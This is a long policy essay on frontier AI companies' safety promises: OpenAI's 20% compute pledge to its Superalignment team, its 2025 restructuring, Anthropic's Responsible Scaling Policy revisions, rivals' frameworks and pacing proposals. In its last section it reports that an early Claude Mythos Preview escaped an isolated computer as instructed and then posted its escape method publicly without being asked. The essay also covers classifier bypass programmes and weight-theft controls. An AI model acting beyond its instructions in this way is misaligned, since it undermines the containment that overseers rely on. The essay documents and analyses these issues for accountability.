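Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power in July 2023, and its total grew tenfold by the fourth year. The table shows how many units the research would get under each reading.

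| Reading | Year 1 (total 100) | Year 2 (total 215) | Year 3 (total 464) | Year 4 (total 1,000) | Share of year 4 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the growing total | 20 | 43 | 93 | 200 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2% of the 2023 stock for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 1.4% |

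Over four years, the first reading provides about 356 units and the last two provide 20 each. The words "to date" are strong evidence against the first, because they fix the stock at its 2023 size. The second is probably what most people would understand by "dedicating 20%". Even under that reading, the share falls from a fifth to a fiftieth once the company's total computing power has grown tenfold.

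The promise was ambiguous in two more ways that could reduce the amount the team received. "Secured" might mean chips in operation or chips on order. OpenAI also promised the compute for work on the problem rather than to the team, and expected "many teams to contribute". It did exclude work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer, since it described Superalignment as additional to that work.

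### Refusals, resignation and the end of the team

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team all said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI gave the team a much smaller allocation in its ordinary budget, which it reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

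The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. But according to one source, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated, so the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning, in which case the failed attempt to remove Altman can't fully explain them.

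Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than eleven months into its planned four years, and moved its about 25 remaining members to other work.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. This is a reasonable research strategy because experiments on real systems can expose a bad theory. But OpenAI had promised the compute for making superintelligence safe, and had treated the safety of current models as separate work.

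If Kahn's sources are right and the promise meant 20 units a year, OpenAI broke it in the first year. On the 5% reading, their testimony doesn't show whether OpenAI broke the promise, since a team can have far fewer than 20 units and still have five. On the last reading, OpenAI could claim to have until July 2027 to keep it, even without the original team. The sources were anonymous, partly because former employees who criticised OpenAI risked losing their shares under its exit agreements, but Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, and only its internal records could show how much compute went to the problem.

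It is hard to excuse OpenAI for leaving its own team to guess how much computing power it had promised. If the company had meant one of the smaller amounts, it could have said so when the team asked for chips.

### The 2025 restructuring

Since 2019, OpenAI's non-profit had controlled the subsidiary that ran its business. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to separate the two and leave the non-profit to do charitable work in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the loss of control. They had a say because they supervise charities, and Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

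OpenAI changed the plan and completed it on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists several powers it kept. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board.

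The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the foundation to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, called the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

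The foundation's independence is the weak point, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board. California required that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in serving only on the foundation's board. About six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has warned of an irreversible loss of control. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company, two of the foundation's eleven directors now serve only on its board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from the coalition that Hedley helped organise, adds that shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can dismiss the company's directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

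The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the foundation's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter later testified, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. These requests show that the committee has used its authority, though they don't prove that it would stop a release worth billions.

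### Does the charter still stand?

The attorneys general also included the charter in their conditions. California required the new company to publish it, and Delaware required the company to use its principles in carrying out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise to assist a rival is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and that it would have to be there to be legally binding. The attorneys general could try to enforce their agreements, but a court would have to decide what "value-aligned" and "close" mean.

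OpenAI has since written a different set of principles, which Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed as democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that the list includes nothing about stepping aside for another project. Altman did expect periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Unlike the 2018 clause, this statement has no trigger and doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop competing. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but did not explain what had happened to the clause.

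In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. The charter was still on its website that month, with the clause intact. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common safety standards.

As far as the public record shows, the charter was still in effect in December 2026. The California agreement that requires OpenAI to publish it can end only if both sides consent in writing. But the clause no longer describes the company's strategy. Common standards might well reduce the risk more than one company's withdrawal would, as Gan's model of three laboratories suggests. They also need the agreement of rivals or governments, whereas OpenAI could have started to honour its 2018 promise alone.

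### The word "safely" and the people who guard a mission

OpenAI has also rewritten its mission statement six times in nine years, according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The last revision removed the word "safely". Willison (2026) traced the wording year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that the 2024 version cut several sentences down to one, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

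Critics treat the deletion as a sign of the company's priorities. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, considers it "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the foundation to attend to safety and the foundation can veto decisions. His view fits the charter, whose 2018 statement of the mission also lacked "safely" and mentioned safety only in the next sentence. The committee can stop a release, which the word alone could never have done.

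Fried is much less confident about the people who hold the veto. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper Fried wrote with Idan Reiter on companies that let guardians of a mission overrule investors. They found only three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overruled them and gave the partner permanent rights.

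Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The board fired Altman in 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. Fried thinks the new structure constrains the guardians no better than the old one did. If the new structure ever made a stock-market listing difficult, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement.

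He prefers Anthropic's arrangement, in which a trust can choose a majority of the board but a supermajority of investors can abolish the trust. He expects the threat of abolition to make the trustees moderate. It may, but trustees who always back down when investors object would be no use when a dangerous model is also very profitable, which is the case that matters most. Three companies are also too few to establish a rule. At OpenAI, the employees' threat to leave did as much to defeat the board as the legal structure did, and giving investors a similar power of abolition would not have changed that.

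### What developers spend on safety now

Anthropic has published a rare figure on how much computing power goes to safety. During a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research compute, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In its prospectus, Anthropic called safety "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among safety, computing power and staff, but gave no amount.

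Anthropic's 6% may be no less generous than OpenAI's 20%, because it is a share of research compute only, which leaves out the chips that answer customers' questions. If a company has 1,000 units of compute and uses 400 for research, 6% of the research compute is 24 units, or 2.4% of the total. That is slightly more than the 20 units that OpenAI's promise would provide in the fourth year on its most natural reading. A figure from a single week can also mislead, because one large training run would lower safety's share.

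The newspaper reports the 6% figure but doesn't explain how Anthropic counted "safety work". The term might include teaching a model to refuse questions about weapons, testing its hacking skills before release, and research on controlling future systems. If those took 2%, 3% and 1% of a company's research compute, the company could truthfully report 6%, even though only the 1% used for controlling future systems went to the problem Superalignment had set out to solve.

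Counting safety teams is no better, because a company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere, or keep a team but give it too few chips, as Leike's colleagues say happened to them. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, lists four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years. One is the mission alignment team, whose end Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported in February 2026.

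In their November statement, Altman and Brockman announced that OpenAI would publish a measure of its models' progress over time, even though the measure would be valuable to competitors. They gave no figure for the share of compute that goes to safety, though that would probably help a competitor less. OpenAI was already dividing its chips among teams every quarter in 2024, so it should have records of those allocations. An auditor could use them to report how much compute went to each kind of safety work and what fraction of the company's total that was.

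## Promises to pause: Anthropic's scaling policy and its rivals' versions

Two months after OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, Anthropic published a much more detailed promise. It listed the dangerous abilities it would test its models for and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic also promised to stop training if the safeguards were not ready, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

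### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic called its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), where "scaling" means training ever larger models. In a later review, Anthropic (2026) described the policy's principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which could repeat some dangerous information but added little to what a search engine offered. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would be able to do.

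Each level had security measures to stop anyone stealing the model's weights and deployment measures to stop users misusing the product. Anthropic was not supposed to train the model further without the security measures or release it without the deployment measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original explanation that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind.

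A rule like this fails if a model becomes dangerous between two tests. Anthropic therefore promised to test at least every three months, and whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, had grown fourfold. It also wanted its tests to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. The effective compute of a model that passed could then grow at most fourfold before the next test, so the model could not reach the threshold unnoticed.

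The arithmetic behind the sixfold buffer worked, but nobody knew how to measure the buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It had also finished a round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most, which is plausible. But the public learned of them only because the company reported them, and it responded partly by relaxing the rules. Version 2.0 of the policy, published the same day, dropped the fixed buffer and allowed six months between tests.

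A footnote in version 2.0 also made an exception. If a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since it would be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge that total risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. From October 2024, the promise to pause was therefore conditional on what rivals did, although few people outside the field noticed.

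### Claude Opus 4 and the third safety level

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one experiment, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%.

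Having a good plan is still far from having a weapon, and Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But since version 2.0 of its policy, the company had needed to make a positive case that a model was safely below the threshold. It could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

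The main new deployment measure was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read each prompt and Claude's answer as Claude writes it, and block material that could help someone make such weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders who found ways around the classifiers. To protect the weights, it reported more than a hundred security controls. Two people had to approve access to the weights, for example, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. If the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than eleven days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. (Both numbers are invented.)

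Anthropic had changed two requirements shortly before the release. One was its original promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would have had to publish a definition of ASL-4 by the time it built an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise on 31 March, less than eight weeks before the release.

The second change came on 14 May, eight days before the release. Of the insiders who might steal the model, the ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government, from the threats it covers. Anthropic now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that the main danger at this level is large numbers of people using Claude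 without its filters, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft, and that few employees would be capable of theft. That is a fair point about likelihood, but one thief who published the weights would give everyone an unfiltered model permanently. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its defences would have met the old wording, but if they would not have, the edit spared Anthropic a delay.

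The policy still made a difference in May 2025. Anthropic added protections before it had proof they were necessary, and customers had to put up with the classifiers' mistakes. But the safeguards were ready on release day, so the company never had to show that it would pause without them.

### What version 3.0 removed

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that commitment with two lists: what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the second list unilaterally.

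Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, by Duffy and Eadicicco, also reports that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were more informative, but by the time one ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic could apply safeguards on such evidence, but it could not persuade governments or rivals to do the same. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that higher levels would need.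 Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The last reason is an odd one for dropping a promise to pause, because Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind and was now predicting that they would. A critic could say the promise was meant for exactly this situation. Anthropic could reply that it had expected governments to be involved by then, and that it had a temporary pause in mind rather than one with no prospect of ending.

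The timing of the policy rewrite invites suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risk of sabotage, which Anthropic published anyway, so the old policy was not about to force a pause. But the company could see that it was approaching the harder thresholds. The Pentagon's ultimatum of the same day is a less likely cause, because Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had been pushing for it for about a year.

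### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Anthropic replaced the old rules with three new practices. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must describe the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. In certain cases it must let outside experts review the report and publish their opinion.

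Anthropic has delivered some of this. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers, and judged that the system did at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the argument that its models are safe into numbered claims, such as that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", and lists ways each could be wrong. This is more useful to critics than a simple assurance, because they can attack a particular step.

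Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the risk. A model is "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could replace a world-leading expert on biological weapons, but not Anthropic's own engineers, would not count. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of the company's directors, may request a review in other cases. Anthropic has gone further than this duty requires by having METR review several of its reports.

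Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, fixed testing schedule, duty to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer gap between tests, no fixed buffer, exception for reckless rivals |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold, no duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
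| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes more kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general duty to pause; roadmaps, Risk Reports and some outside review |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; Anthropic states that it may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons |
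| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Steady progress does not cross the AI research threshold; at least 200 employees, rather than all regular staff, see the full Risk Report |

The July change to the AI research threshold matters because so much depends on that threshold. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up, probably because of automation, to two years' worth in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute, two years' worth is equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

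Suppose that scarce chips or data would have slowed progress to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold. AI would then be doubling the pace of research, yet the threshold in version 3.4 would not be crossed. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect an explosive loop of self-improvement, and a trend like this one is likely to continue rather than accelerate. The reasoning is sound for that purpose, but it also means that Anthropic could depend almost entirely on AI to do its research without owing anyone a review or a delay.

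In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He gave no figure, but if he meant that the pace had doubled, Anthropic would be near or past its own threshold.

### When Anthropic would still have to stop

An appendix on competitors, which dates from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), describes two situations in which the company must delay. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. It must then delay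 until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If Anthropic builds a highly capable model while a careless rival is two months behind, the first rule doesn't apply because the rival will soon catch up, and the second doesn't apply because the rival is careless. Anthropic may then continue, even though theorists such as Armstrong and colleagues expect the most corner-cutting in a close race with a careless rival. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* described the new policy as allowing Anthropic to continue if a competitor had already released a comparable model. The exception is broader than that, since it also covers a competitor that will soon have one.

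The first rule will rarely apply. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second rule requires strong evidence about other companies' safeguards, which they mostly do not disclose.

If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because its rivals are dangerous too, its board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, which must compare Anthropic's models with its rivals'. Otherwise the decision falls to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that the policy is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and that everything depends on whether one trusts the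 company.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both loosened their promises in 2025, before Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and to keep developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework around two levels of capability, High and Critical. The new version requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with a High capability, and during development as well if the capability is Critical. OpenAI committed to halting development of a model with a Critical capability until it had specified what the safeguards for that level should be.

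The same document lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened. It would also have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The announcement requirement is valuable because outsiders would know that OpenAI was using the exception. The last condition is weak if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguards would then meet it.

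Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning level before the right protections were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold, or take further steps to keep the model below the danger level. In February 2025 it said instead that its response *may* involve a hold. It added that whether it adopts the framework's protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It still requires internal approval of a safety case before it releases a model with a critical capability, and in September 2025 it extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

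Meta's framework of February 2025 had the plainest rule. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophes on its list if it could not reduce the risk. It would not release a model that gave significant help but fell short of uniquely enabling a catastrophe. The word "uniquely" works much like the other companies' exceptions for rivals, because a Meta model no longer meets that test once another company's model can do the same thing.

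| Company and text | Must hold back a release if | Must stop development if | Effect of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Same conditions as for development | It clearly leads with a highly capable model it cannot show to be safe, or it lags behind rivals that are all demonstrably safe | Duty lapses when the lead does |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model with a High capability lacks sufficient safeguards | A model with a Critical capability lacks them | May lower its requirements, with a public notice |
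| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Nobody has approved the safety case | No firm duty | May depend on others' conduct |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model gives significant help towards a catastrophe | The model uniquely enables one and Meta cannot reduce the risk | A rival's equal model ends the uniqueness |

On paper, OpenAI's 2025 rule is stricter than Anthropic's current one because it applies whether or not OpenAI is ahead. But each company decides whether its own model has reached the level that triggers the duty, and each can rewrite its policy. The reviewers Axios cites called the changes across the industry "moving the goalposts". They based their grades mostly on public documents and a survey of the companies, and several of them are well-known campaigners on AI risk, but the successive versions of the policies support their criticism.

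### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

By the summer of 2026, several companies had slowed some of their work after security incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. Later the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a general slowdown. In 2023, Amodei had thought the idea made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now argued that researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, so even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

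The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to its employees'. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step and made the other two depend on other companies and governments.

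The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own rules, examine both its finished models and how it trains them, and report incidents. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Amodei as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts". He compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators station inside banks. But those supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and can ask them to leave. Amodei wants governments to make the arrangement compulsory for all frontier developers, which would remove most of that difference.

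Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and the company has since signed agreements with four evaluation firms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he proposed no policy for xAI.

About a month after the essay, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its assessments. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture were also evaluating Anthropic, which was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine.

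Anthropic has quickly begun to keep this promise, but it is less clear whether it has kept all of it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says that neither is providing the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR could help settle this by publishing a list of what it asked to see and what Anthropic refused, in general terms if necessary.

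Embedded evaluators could also make Anthropic's remaining duty to pause more meaningful. One of the duty's two rules applies only when there is strong evidence that competitors have contained the risk, and evaluators at those companies could provide that evidence. If they reported that OpenAI's and Google's safeguards were better, Anthropic would have to catch up before it continued.

### Fourteen days

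On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes five principles for legislation and some voluntary steps. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will do great good, and he thinks it can be built safely. In January he had said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined, and thezvi asks him to say directly whether he now objects to pausing at all or only to pausing alone.

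The most specific new commitment concerns recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Anthropic calls this an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes the gap between the 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require.

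Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude would need six more generations after self-improvement takes off to reach a critical level of ability. The six waits would total 84 days, and even that overstates the delay, because the previous model can continue the research during each wait. Under Amodei's proposed law, the six waits would total 360 to 540 days, which might be enough to investigate each model seriously. Two weeks could still be long enough to catch a glaring fault, and evaluators could easily tell if the rule were broken, which is not true of most of the current RSP.

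### The "MisAnthropic" statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". The National counted at least 80 signatories and quoted the statement's conclusion that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests, and racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public while boasting to investors that self-improvement is a "competitive advantage". Anthropic did not immediately respond.

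According to Mint, the signatories include people who want AI to slow down and people who want it to speed up. Among them are the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival xAI. The two camps can agree that Anthropic doesn't do what it says without agreeing on what it should do. Those who want a slowdown will object most to the loss of the pause, so restoring Anthropic's old promise would satisfy them. It would do little for those who want faster progress, who are more likely to share the view of Brivael Le Pogam, an entrepreneur who attacked Amodei's November proposals. Freedom Bunker reports that he said the proposals would let established companies write the rules and shut out competitors, and that nobody would be watching the regulators.

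The breadth of support therefore reflects the company's reputation more than the pause. Critics say the promise to pause failed when it became hard to keep. In February, Anthropic wrote that the situation in which it would have to stop while others continued had "not yet arisen". So it never broke a duty to pause that had taken effect, and it changed the policy openly, by a procedure the policy allowed. But a promise about how one will act under future pressure is useful only if it is still in force when the pressure comes. Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected to face the situation that would require it to pause. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on the promise, and that the reversal makes every later promise harder to believe, including promises between companies or to governments.

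The charge is less convincing as an account of Anthropic's character, because in the same week the company risked billions of dollars by refusing the Pentagon's terms. It was evidently willing to take that risk to keep a promise that it thought would do some good on its own. The question is whether a pause by one company would also do some good or, as Anthropic claims, could make the world less safe.

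Anthropic made its fullest case in June, when, according to Quartz (2026), it argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation needed. A real slowdown would require several leading companies in several countries to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped. That would be hard because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

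This is a good argument against a long pause by a company that is only slightly ahead, but a much weaker one against a short pause. Anthropic has since delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called this "very substantial" given how close the race is, yet Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced it. Investors may have been reacting to other news, but they plainly did not expect Anthropic to lose its place because of the delay. The company could have kept a duty to pause for a fixed time, say three months, whenever its safeguards fell short. That would have limited how far a pause could set it back without leaving the decision entirely to its executives.

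Anthropic's claim is also hard to square with its belief in a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices. Both can be true, because rivals can copy a filter more easily than a pause. But in Gan's model of three laboratories, the others slowed down somewhat when one did. And if companies influence their rivals as much as Amodei says, they can spread bad practices too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added exceptions based on rivals' behaviour in 2025, some months after Anthropic wrote its own, but Anthropic's 2026 change made it harder for anyone to criticise them.

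Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out. The 2023 policy included an imperfect way to do so. Anthropic would run a test, and if the result was bad and the safeguards were not ready, it would have to stop, regardless of what its leaders believed.

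## Models held back and training paused in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model in 2026, and both paused some of their training. By then Anthropic had given up most of its duty to pause, while OpenAI still had a written rule for its most dangerous models. A company may also stop because of an accident or outside pressure, and its reason for stopping gives some idea of what it will do next time. A pause after an accident shows only that the company responds to accidents, while a rule can make it stop before anyone gets hurt.

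### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. It gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted its partners to fix such flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

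In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described an early version that researchers had told to break out of an isolated computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't tell whether the model would get into a well-guarded one.

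Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. The voluntary restriction speaks well of the company's judgement, but Anthropic could end it whenever it liked. It said it wanted better safeguards first, but did not set a test they had to pass.

The public waited two months for a release. On 9 June Anthropic published a joint system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but released only Fable to the public. By November it was selling the successors to both models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the case for a public release depended on the safeguards.

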